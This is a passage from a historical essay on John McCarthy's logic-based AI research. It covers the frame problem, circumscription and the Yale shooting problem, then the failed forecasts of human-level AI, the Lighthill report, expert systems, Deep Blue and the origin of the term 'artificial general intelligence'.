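| 1 | `clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x) → loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l` | If nothing is on *x*, place *l* is free and *x* is not too heavy, then moving *x* to *l* puts it there |
| 2 | `colour(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c` | Painting *x* gives it the new colour |

Suppose that in situation S0 a red block A and a block B stand on a table with nothing on top of them. The robot paints A blue, which leads to S1, and then moves A onto B, which leads to S2:

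`S1 = result(paint(A, blue), S0)`

`S2 = result(move(A, top(B)), S1)`

Axiom 2 makes A blue in S1. Axiom 1 should put A on top of B in S2, but it requires both tops to be clear in S1, and the program can establish only that they were clear in S0. The two axioms don't rule out the possibility that painting A dropped a third block on it. They also don't determine whether A is still blue after the move.

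To close the gaps, McCarthy added four *frame axioms*, which state what an action leaves alone.

| No. | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `colour(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = colour(y, s)` | Moving a block changes no colours |
| 4 | `y ≠ x → loc(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = loc(y, s)` | Moving one block leaves the others where they are |
| 5 | `loc(x, result(paint(y, c), s)) = loc(x, s)` | Painting a block moves nothing |
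| 6 | `y ≠ x → colour(x, result(paint(y, c), s)) = colour(x, s)` | Painting one block leaves the others' colours alone |

By axiom 5, every block is in the same place in S1 as in S0. If a place counts as clear when no block is there, both tops are still clear, so by axiom 1, A ends up on B. By axiom 3, A stays blue.

### The frame problem

Two axioms describing what the actions change required four more for what they leave unchanged. In general, *n* actions and *m* changeable facts make *m* × *n* pairs, and each pair in which the action doesn't change the fact needs a frame axiom. With 20 actions and 50 facts, that is up to 1,000 frame axioms, or 960 if each action changes two facts.

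McCarthy wanted a general database of common sense that people would keep adding to. With 50 facts and 20 actions, it could need up to 1,000 frame axioms, which are sentences stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. A computer can easily store that many, but each new fact brings up to 20 more and each new action up to 50, so nobody ever finishes describing an action. McCarthy named this the *frame problem*. Other people later used the term for other things, and he remarked that he "had it first".

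The related *qualification problem* is that an action works only if certain conditions hold, and nobody can list them all. One of McCarthy's examples is that wearing clothes is a precondition for air travel, yet no travel agent mentions it. The *ramification problem* concerns an action's side effects, such as a lamp moving when someone moves the table under it.

The theorem provers of 1969 could not control their search, and McCarthy admitted that they made the situation calculus too slow to use as he had proposed. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nilsson avoided this problem with a planning program called STRIPS, which used logic only to reason within a single situation. STRIPS kept a list of sentences that were true at the moment, and each action had a set of sentences to delete and a set to add. Everything else on the list stayed. This was fast, but if the list contained "A is left of C" and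 the programmer forgot to have the program delete it when A moved, the program went on treating it as true. McCarthy complained that programmers had to choose their facts delicately to avoid such contradictions, which made their descriptions much less general than his own.

### Birds that fly unless something is wrong

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never invalidates an earlier conclusion. But people who are told that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety can fly, then drop that assumption when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Minsky used this example in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to argue that logic was unsuitable for common sense. Someone can always think of another exception, such as a dead bird or one with its feet set in concrete. McCarthy wrote *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) in response.

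McCarthy had already introduced a way to formalise jumping to a conclusion in *Circumscription*. People often assume that the only objects with some property are those they can show to have it. *Circumscription* turns this assumption into a formula. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1985) applied the method mainly to a single property, `ab`, short for "abnormal". Everything is abnormal in some way, so he attached `ab` to separate aspects of a thing. For example, a bird that cannot fly may still have normal feathers.

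McCarthy (2004) gave a short version of the bird example:

| No. | Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x)` | Things normally don't fly |
| 2 | `bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x))` | Birds are an exception to sentence 1 |
| 3 | `bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)` | Birds normally fly |
| 4 | `penguin(x) → ab(aspect2(x))` | Penguins are an exception to sentence 3 |
| 5 | `penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x)` | Penguins normally don't fly |

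Write `A(ab, flies)` for all five sentences together. Write `ab′ < ab` if everything abnormal according to `ab′` is also abnormal according to `ab`, but not the other way round. With `∀` for "for every", the circumscription is:

`A(ab, flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ [A(ab′, flies′) → ¬(ab′ < ab)]`

In words, the five sentences are true, and they could not all stay true if we removed any abnormalities without adding others, even if we changed which things fly. The facts about which things are birds and penguins stay fixed.

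Nothing makes a stone abnormal, so by sentence 1 it doesn't fly. Sentence 2 makes a canary abnormal in aspect 1, but nothing makes it abnormal in aspect 2, so by sentence 3 it flies. A penguin is abnormal in aspect 2 as well, which blocks sentence 3, but it is normal in aspect 3, so by sentence 5 it doesn't fly. The things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins. To cover birds with their feet in concrete, someone can add two more sentences like 4 and 5 without changing the old ones.

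The method handles Minsky's exceptions one at a time and doesn't need to know how many birds can fly. McCarthy pointed out that the rule that birds fly can be a convention for communicating, whether or not most birds fly. For example, if a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, a judge will not accept the excuse that nobody said the bird could fly.

It also depends on choices a person must make with the answer in mind. Without sentence 2, the formula does not determine whether a bird is abnormal for flying or abnormal for not flying. In a longer version of the example, McCarthy found that if he also let the formula determine which things are birds, ostriches, penguins and canaries, the easiest way to avoid abnormality was to have no birds. He proposed storing a statement of what may vary in a separate "policy" database, but admitted he was not very satisfied with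 the idea.

### The Yale shooting problem

Circumscription seemed to solve the frame problem. One rule can replace all the frame axioms: a fact that is true before an event stays true after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. With 20 actions that each change two facts, this rule and 40 exceptions replace 960 frame axioms. Minimising abnormality should then ensure that all other facts stay true.

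Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, checked whether it did. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, used four axioms about a person and a gun:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun kills them, and so is an exception to the rule that living people stay alive.
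4. Facts persist unless they are abnormal with respect to the event.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. Any reader expects the person to die, but the axioms also allow a second history.

| | Expected history | Other history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun no longer loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
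| The one abnormality | Being alive, at the shot | Being loaded, during the wait |

In the second history, the gun unloads itself during the wait. That is an abnormality, but it prevents the other abnormality, the person's death, because firing an empty gun changes nothing. Each history has one abnormality that cannot be removed, so both are minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that are true in every minimal history, so the program cannot conclude that the person is dead. Strictly, its answer is too weak rather than false, but that is hardly better for a program that has to decide whether to pull the trigger.

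Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two rival systems, Raymond Reiter's default logic and the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle. They thought the problem had gone unnoticed because logicians had worked on technical details, while people with practical problems had used default rules by intuition and hoped, usually without checking, that the logic would support them.

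One reply was to prefer histories in which abnormal changes happen as late as possible. This rules out the gun that unloads itself, since the unloading comes before the death. But it fails when a program has to reason backwards from an outcome to its cause. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) describes a variant called the "murder mystery", which doesn't specify whether the gun was loaded. Someone fires it at Fred and then waits, and afterwards Fred is dead. A detective would conclude that the gun was loaded, but a program that prefers late changes would conclude that the shot was harmless and that Fred died during the wait.

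Vladimir Lifschitz proposed minimising causes instead. Loading a gun causes it to be loaded and firing a loaded gun causes death, but no axiom makes waiting a cause of anything, so the gun stays loaded. McCarthy liked this solution enough to add Lifschitz's axioms as an appendix to a draft of *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987).

In 1991 Reiter did without minimisation. He wrote one *successor-state axiom* for each fluent, covering every way it can become true or stop being true. If a shot also empties the gun, the two axioms for the Yale example are as follows, where `∨` means "or" and `↔` means "exactly when".

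`loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)`

`alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))`

The gun is loaded after the first action because that action is `load`. It is still loaded after the second, because waiting is neither loading nor shooting. The third action is `shoot` and the gun is loaded, so the person is no longer alive. Ordinary logic is enough to reach this conclusion, provided the program includes the fact that loading, waiting and shooting are different actions. This method needs 50 axioms for 50 facts, instead of up to 1,000.

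McCarthy objected that Reiter's method makes it harder to add facts later. For example, to tell the program that taking out the bullets also unloads a gun, someone has to find and rewrite the axiom for `loaded`. McCarthy wanted them to be able to just add a sentence. The objection is fair for a database that many people extend over many years, but it matters little for a warehouse robot whose designers can list everything that might change.

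*Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus* presented McCarthy's own later version, which also covered events that nobody carries out and that happen whenever the situation meets certain conditions. He said it was as concise as Reiter's approach and still let people add sentences freely. By 2004 he judged the frame, qualification and ramification problems "significantly solved" in the situation calculus, though he was still dissatisfied with how it treated simultaneous and continuous events. His judgment seems right for the frame problem as he first stated it, because an author no longer has to write a thousand sentences about what stays the same.

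### What a human-level program would have to cope with

McCarthy's larger aim was generality, which he chose as the subject of his Turing Award lecture in 1971. A draft of *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971) calls for a "general artificial intelligence" able to tackle any problem that a human can. He never got the lecture into a form he was willing to publish. When he tried again in 1986, he wrote that the problem of generality was "almost as unsolved as ever".

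McCarthy thought the key was a language for common sense knowledge that any program could use for any purpose. People know that objects make a noise when they collide. They can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one they heard, or work out from the silence after a squeal of brakes that two cars missed each other. A procedure for making noise would serve only the first of these purposes.

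In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, written in the late 1990s, McCarthy tried to explain why the task was so hard. Scientific theories, and nearly all AI programs, work in a *bounded informatic situation*, in which a person has decided beforehand what could matter. An astronomer who applies Newton's theory to a comet leaves out the gas escaping from it, and has to make a new theory if the gas turns out to be important. People live in the *common sense informatic situation*, in which they have incomplete facts, cannot fully predict the effects of their actions, and have no limit set in advance on what may be relevant.

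McCarthy's favourite illustration was an exam question asking how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner expects students to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. A program that marks the answers needs physics for some and knowledge of roofs, string and janitors for others, and no one can list beforehand all the knowledge it might need.

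People usually start with a narrow version of a problem and widen it when they have to. McCarthy wanted programs to be able to take in new facts in the same way, without starting again, and called this ability *elaboration tolerance*. He tested the idea on an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A programmer can describe any stage of the crossing with the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, and a computer can then solve the puzzle at once. McCarthy collected about 25 variations. In one, a missionary is Jesus Christ and can walk on water. In others, the smallest missionary must not be alone with the largest cannibal, or there is a 10 per cent chance that the river is too rough to cross. The three numbers can't represent these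 changes, so the programmer has to redesign the program, while a person can just read the extra sentence and think again.

Much common sense also uses concepts that nobody can define exactly. Many rocks are neither definitely part of Mount Everest nor definitely outside it, yet Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay certainly climbed it in 1953. McCarthy thought defining such concepts precisely was a waste of time, and wanted programs to draw firm conclusions from them anyway.

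He also wanted programs to treat *contexts* as objects they could reason about. A critic can nearly always find a wider context in which a given axiom fails. Even "the book is on the table" becomes doubtful in a spacecraft, where it is unclear how much gravity the word "on" requires. McCarthy therefore wrote `holds(p, C)` for "*p* is true in context *C*". For example, the name Holmes refers to a judge in the context of American legal history, and to the judge's father, a poet, in the context of American literary history. A program has to use both contexts, and reason from outside them, to state how the two men are related. McCarthy believed there was no most general context, so a human-level program would have to be able to step outside whichever one it was using.

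The last requirement in the paper is *introspection*, which means that a program can examine its own state. At a minimum, it should be able to judge whether it is spending its thinking time well. People also draw conclusions about the world from what they know about themselves. Someone who has never heard of an elder brother concludes that there isn't one, because "If I had an elder brother, I'd know it". Reasoning about knowledge is difficult in logic because logic normally lets one replace equals by equals. Suppose Mike and Mary share a telephone, and Pat knows Mike's number but doesn't know that it is also Mary's. A program that replaced "Mike's number" with "Mary's number" would wrongly conclude that Pat knows Mary's number. McCarthy's solution was to distinguish the number itself from the concept "Mary's number", and to treat knowledge as a relation to the concept.

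McCarthy insisted that these requirements did not depend on his preference for logic. A neural network would have to meet them too. They are therefore more useful than most of his formulas for judging later systems.

### Textbooks, two-year-olds and 500 years

McCarthy repeatedly named things that no program could do, though he never drew up a formal test. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (McCarthy, 2005), he pointed out that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. This is a demanding test because textbook authors leave out what readers already know. In 2004 he had listed as an open question what people would have to build into a system before it could learn from books and by asking questions. In 2007 he wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading, and that they had some abilities that children develop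 only as teenagers but lacked others that two-year-olds have.

McCarthy also judged programs by how much computation they needed. If one needed far more than a person to do a task equally well, he took this as proof that its designers had not understood how the task works. He wanted programs to consider no more possibilities than people do, and said that he and Tom Costello had come close on the 15 puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles around a tray. This test measures the designers' understanding more than the machine's ability, and an engineer who only wants a working program has no reason to care how many possibilities it tries.

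McCarthy kept his estimates of the time left vague on purpose. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), he said that the goal needed major conceptual advances and was "probably far off". When he gave his range of five to 500 years in 2004, he also said that more of the same would not be enough, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, bigger neural nets, or more axioms for Cyc, a large hand-written collection of common sense facts. He then offered his own ideas, but warned that they were most likely not enough either. In October 2006, he wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that logical AI still had no well-accepted, plausible plan for reaching human level.

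A range from 2009 to 2504 can hardly turn out wrong, so it tells us little about when human-level AI would arrive.

### Why no general reasoner came of it

The year after the Yale shooting paper, McDermott published *A Critique of Pure Reason*, which attacked a research programme he had worked on himself. Hayes and others had proposed writing down what everybody knows in logic first and worrying about programs later. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if most thinking is deduction, because then logic alone determines what the axioms imply, and an author can check them without a program. But people who plan a trip or guess why the car won't start are mostly not deducing anything. He saw the nonmonotonic logics as a failed attempt to cover such cases.

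Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott, so both inventors of one of the main nonmonotonic logics now doubted that most reasoning is deductive. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. They compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the argument.

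McCarthy began a reply to McDermott in October 1986. In notes headed *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he called some of McDermott's difficulties real and others imaginary. He remained optimistic, though he thought the problems might take a long time to solve. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he agreed that Hayes's work on everyday physics was on the wrong track, but because he thought Hayes had chosen a clumsy way of representing objects in space and time. His usual defence was that critics blame logic when a formal language fails, although a different choice of concepts might have succeeded. He also conceded that people don't seem to use logic as their basic way of storing knowledge, but he was concerned with how people ought to think.

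The defence is partly correct, since Reiter's axioms are written in ordinary logic and solved the shooting problem where the first attempt had failed. But the defence also means that no failure could count against the programme, because there is always another set of concepts to try.

McDermott's criticism is strongest against the order in which McCarthy worked. McCarthy put off writing a program because he wanted to learn how to express common sense in logic first. He acknowledged in 1986 that very few people had tried to build the Advice Taker in the years after he proposed it. The main attempt was Fischer Black's 1964 doctoral thesis at Harvard. Without a program, nobody found out what a large set of axioms would imply, and even four axioms about a gun had an unintended consequence.

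A program would have had to find the relevant facts among millions, a problem Bar-Hillel raised in 1958. McCarthy knew that richer languages make this search harder. In Prolog, a programming language based on a restricted form of logic, one can define a container as sterile if it is sealed and every bacterium in it is dead. But a program that uses this definition directly has to deal with the bacteria one by one. To infer that heating a sealed can will kill them all, a program has to reason about every bacterium at once, including those it has no names for. McCarthy wanted the full language of logic and a way to control the search.

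McCarthy had meant to provide that control by letting people advise the program about its own reasoning. Almost 40 years after the Advice Taker paper, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had been able to "get a start on the problem". He said that heuristics were where the quality of computer performance fell furthest short of human performance, though computers' enormous advantage in speed hid this in many applications. The lack of control over reasoning seems to be the main reason the research programme did not produce a general reasoner, since better axioms would not have helped a program that could not decide which of them to use.

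The other obstacle was writing the knowledge by hand. Whenever McCarthy settled on some axioms, he could think of situations in which they failed, and even with circumscription he found that the general database "still seems elusive". Cyc's builders tried to build one anyway, and in 2007 he described the result as large but spotty. Some of his critics held that people reason from remembered examples and need no general axioms, and he wished them luck in saying precisely how that would work.

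The programme did produce a research field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* dates the rise of *knowledge representation* to the 1980s, with its own conferences from 1989, which regularly cover nonmonotonic logic and reasoning about plans. Reiter's group built a programming language, GOLOG, on the situation calculus. These tools are useful for bounded problems, in which a person has already decided what matters, but McCarthy had wanted the program to decide that itself.

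In 1986 McCarthy wrote that he might be discouraged from continuing with logic if people who worked without it "were having significant success in achieving generality". In 2004 he still saw no such success, and called logic the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried".

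## Missed forecasts, narrower aims and the new name AGI, 1957 to 2007

McCarthy refused to predict when human-level AI would arrive, but some of his colleagues were bolder. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech, written with Allen Newell, to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) separated well-structured problems, which can be put into numbers and solved by a known method, from ill-structured ones. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find words, not numbers, and has only a vague idea of what would make one policy better than another. Simon said that computers were beginning to solve ill-structured problems too, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

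Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's evidence. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell two letters apart, one that designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint. He admitted that there were still very few successful examples, then made four forecasts for the next ten years.

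| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | In 1997 Deep Blue beat the champion in a match, though it never held the title |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, perhaps the 1990s |
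| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs | This has not happened |

The theorem of 1996 answered the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. A program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois found the proof, but people had supplied the question. If that result is too minor to count, the forecast was not met until the systems of the 2020s. It is even harder to say when the musical forecast was met. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but the forecast required approval from critics. Simon's target was also easy, since "a competent judge" had already told him that the Illinois computer's music was aesthetically interesting.

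The forecast about psychology was wrong about "most theories", but the field did move in the predicted direction. Psychologists began to explain behaviour by internal data structures that nobody can observe directly, and McCarthy credited AI research with this change.

Simon and Minsky also gave dates for general machine intelligence. In a 1965 book on automation, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about 30 years, which gives a date of 1997. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he said the magazine had misquoted him. The 1967 forecast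 is more reliable evidence of his views because it comes from his own book.

No machine came close by 1985 or 1997. McCarthy, who knew all the forecasters well, thought such forecasts came about when someone invented a general scheme and believed that any problem would fit into it once a person had added the relevant knowledge. The inventor could then set a date, because only work seemed to remain. McCarthy wrote that the inventors might have met their dates if they had been right about their schemes.

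### Why the early programs did not scale

One of these schemes was the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Newell, Simon and Shaw began in 1957. It looks for a difference between the present state and the goal, then for an action that reduces it. In Newell and Simon's illustration, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start, so the father now has the smaller goal of making it work. He needs a new battery for that, and a garage sells them.

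GPS could follow a chain like this only after a person had listed the objects, the kinds of difference and the actions that reduce each kind. McCarthy credited Newell and Simon with the first real start on programming general intelligence, but he thought their view of problem solving as transforming one expression into another by permitted steps was inadequate. Newell spent much of the next thirty years working on the inflexibility of these early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

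Even a well-described problem could be too large for a program to solve. A chess position allows about 40 moves, so a program that considers one move by each player has 40 × 40 = 1,600 positions to examine. The table shows how long a complete search would take on a slow computer and a fast one.

| Moves ahead, counting both players' | Positions | At 1,000 positions a second | At 200 million a second |
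|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1.6 seconds | Less than 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 43 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 47 days | 20 seconds |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 208 years | 9 hours |
| 10 | 10,500 trillion | 330,000 years | 1.7 years |

In the same time, the fast computer does 200,000 times as much work but searches only about three moves further ahead. This growth in the work needed for each extra move is called the *combinatorial explosion*.

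McCarthy was one of several people who found a way to search fewer positions, now called *alpha-beta*. If a move would let the opponent take the program's queen, the program can reject it without examining the opponent's other replies. At best, this cuts a search eight moves ahead from 6.6 trillion positions to about 5 million. The number still grows exponentially, but more slowly. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described avoiding this explosion as the central task of intelligence.

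Chess has fixed rules, but in ordinary life a program also needs knowledge that nobody thinks to mention. Bar-Hillel, the critic of the Advice Taker, gave an example from machine translation in 1960. A boy is looking for his toy box and finds it in the pen. To see that "pen" here means a playpen, a translator has to know that a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact, and there are millions like it.

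A program with little knowledge could not understand the problem, but adding facts enlarged the search. If 10 facts apply at each step, a program looking for a ten-step argument has 10^10 sequences to choose from. If 100 apply, it has 10^20, which was too many to search.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing since 1965 that more facts and faster search would not help. In a report for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon had done much of their work, he compared AI to alchemy, whose early results had given no reason to expect gold. He developed the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A good chess player, he wrote, notices that one part of the board looks promising before counting out any moves there. People in a situation also see at once which facts matter and what an ambiguous remark means. Dreyfus thought they could do this because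 they have bodies, needs and a familiar world. A program would need a rule for which facts matter, then another rule for when the first applies, and so on without end.

McCarthy described Dreyfus's position too broadly when he summed it up as the claim that AI is impossible. Dreyfus's main arguments concern programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Despite their quarrel, both men held that nobody can list in advance everything that may be relevant to an everyday problem. McCarthy concluded that logic needed to be extended, while Dreyfus thought it was the wrong tool. McCarthy never found a way to control a program's search through a large body of facts, so Dreyfus has the better record on this question. Dreyfus did worse on chess, where he had mocked how poorly programs played and then lost a game to one in 1967.

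The next attack came from someone with influence over money. Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, wanted help in judging requests for AI funding and asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, to survey the field. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the research into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, which he approved of in principle
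- B, building robots, which he also called a bridge between A and C
- C, computer studies of the central nervous system

He thought work in category B was worthwhile only if it helped the other two categories, and that it had not done so. General methods ran into the combinatorial explosion, and programs succeeded only where people had put in detailed knowledge of the subject. Chess programs played no better than an experienced amateur.

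In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three researchers, Donald Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and McCarthy. McCarthy answered that Lighthill's three categories left out AI itself, an argument he set out more fully in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He saw AI as a science of problems and the ways to solve them, separate from both applications and the study of brains. He wrote, for example, that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

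Lighthill had pointed out that ordinary engineering had done better than AI at landing aircraft automatically. McCarthy replied that radio signals guide those aircraft to a straight runway that somebody has kept clear. AI would be needed to land on a dirt strip that the machine had to find for itself and that might have cows, potholes or mud on it. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it.

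This is a good defence of the subject, but it does not answer many of Lighthill's complaints about the results. McCarthy conceded several of them and added his own. He wrote that too many researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, meaning that they got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining the mechanism that made it possible. He called the field "only moderately successful". He had also bet £250 on computer chess improving by 1978, and lost when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program of the day.

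Lighthill's own forecast failed too. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years category A would become ordinary engineering, category C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category B, which included building robots. Researchers were still building robots in 1998, when the 25 years ended.

The Science Research Council ended its support for AI at most British universities, and large-scale public funding did not return until 1983. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also cut AI funding in the mid-1970s, mainly because Congress wanted it to pay for work with direct military uses. McCarthy once told one of the agency's managers about a student whose chess program might help explain how to recognise complex patterns in general. The manager agreed, but asked that the student "kindly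 not acknowledge our support" in his dissertation.

### Expert systems

Researchers who needed to show results turned to problems with clear boundaries. To build an *expert system*, a programmer known as a knowledge engineer interviews specialists and writes what they know as rules. One of MYCIN's rules says that if an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7 out of 1. Should a second rule support the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4, the program closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap:

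0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

The method avoids both difficulties that had stopped the general programs. A program with a few hundred rules about blood infections has little to search, and the doctor using it supplies the everyday knowledge. From 1980 the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system to work out which parts each customer's order required, and many companies followed. Other systems helped decide whether to accept credit card purchases.

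McCarthy used the medical program MYCIN to show how an expert system can fail at the limits of its knowledge. If a user enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea, which a doctor would know to give, the patient would probably die of dehydration first.

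McCarthy did not object to useful programs, but in the late 1990s he complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many researchers to "mistakenly redefine AI". Under the new definitions, a person would permanently do part of the job, as the doctor does with MYCIN, and human-level AI would no longer be part of the field. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy added that this redefinition did the most harm to students who took it seriously. A program's lack of common sense doesn't matter to a hospital that wants better prescriptions, since its doctors already have it. But a field that measures its progress by such programs can improve for decades without learning how to build common sense into a machine.

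### Chess, the fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds quickly. McCarthy adopted the comparison. Chess requires only some of the mechanisms of intelligence, so researchers can study those closely, and its rules and results are clear.

IBM turned hostile to AI and dropped it in 1959, but it later built Deep Blue, the computer that finally beat a world chess champion. Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. Hundreds of special chips allowed it to examine up to 200 million positions a second. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play with a formula that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had helped refine. It then chose the move that led to the best score it could force.

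One odd move by Deep Blue left Kasparov wondering whether a person had intervened or the machine had shown creativity. The magazine Distillations reports that this uncertainty unsettled him in the deciding game, in which he blundered. Years later Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, revealed that a glitch had produced the move.

A month after the match, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for races. "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He named three things that human players do and the winning programs mostly did not:

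- *Choosing moves.* People examine only a few promising moves. Early programs did the same but sometimes threw out good ones, so from about 1969 programmers let the computer look at everything.
- *Learning from a parallel case.* An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a similar position. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times over.
- *Dividing the board.* People analyse the king's side and the queen's side partly separately, then consider how they interact. On a board 32 squares wide they would play almost as well as on a normal one, while the programs would be unable to search deeply.

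A Go player can have up to 361 moves to choose from in a position. Programs still played the game very badly in 2007, which McCarthy called a "scandalous weakness". He wanted chess tournaments with strict limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that programs would win through better ideas rather than faster hardware.

Drew McDermott, the critic of McCarthy's logic, took Deep Blue's win more seriously. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admitted that a year earlier he had told his students it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players. He compared denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

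McCarthy was right that Deep Blue's win brought general intelligence no closer, since the machine could only play chess. But he had been wrong about what chess required. In his reply to Lighthill, he had predicted that master-level play would take more than better tree search, because a program would have to recognise patterns and apply chess ideas to them. By 1983, a machine called Belle had reached master level largely by searching faster. He learned from this that chess needed less of human intelligence than he had supposed, which made it less useful for studying intelligence.

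McCarthy's belief that a program could play like a champion with far less computation held up better. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, then beat one of the strongest conventional programs. It examined about a thousandth as many positions a second, using a neural network to pick out promising moves. Kasparov welcomed it as proof that people could still learn about thinking from chess. However, AlphaZero needed millions of practice games, and nobody wrote down its judgment in a form McCarthy could have read.

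### Artificial general intelligence

By the 1990s, "AI" could mean a chess computer, a program that checked credit cards, or the field's original aim of general machine intelligence. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used a more specific term, "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular machines. He warned of an arms race between countries whose factories could copy themselves and, with artificial general intelligence, run without people. He meant systems that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace human brains in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

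The phrase did not catch on. A few years later Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a collection of papers with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". He recalled in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he found the title too edgy, because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but had nothing better. He learned about Gubrud only afterwards.

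Peter Voss, another researcher in the group, remembered it a little differently. According to *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), he and others decided soon after 2000 that it was time to return to AI's original goal, and found only about a dozen people working on it. In his account, he, Goertzel and Legg picked the name together.

The book came out at the end of 2006 with a copyright date of 2007. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024) dates the term to 2007, ten years too late, but quotes the start of the editors' definition. They meant systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown when people built the systems. The book also quotes Minsky, who forty years earlier had expected the work to be nearly finished by then, complaining that only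 a small community had concentrated on general intelligence.

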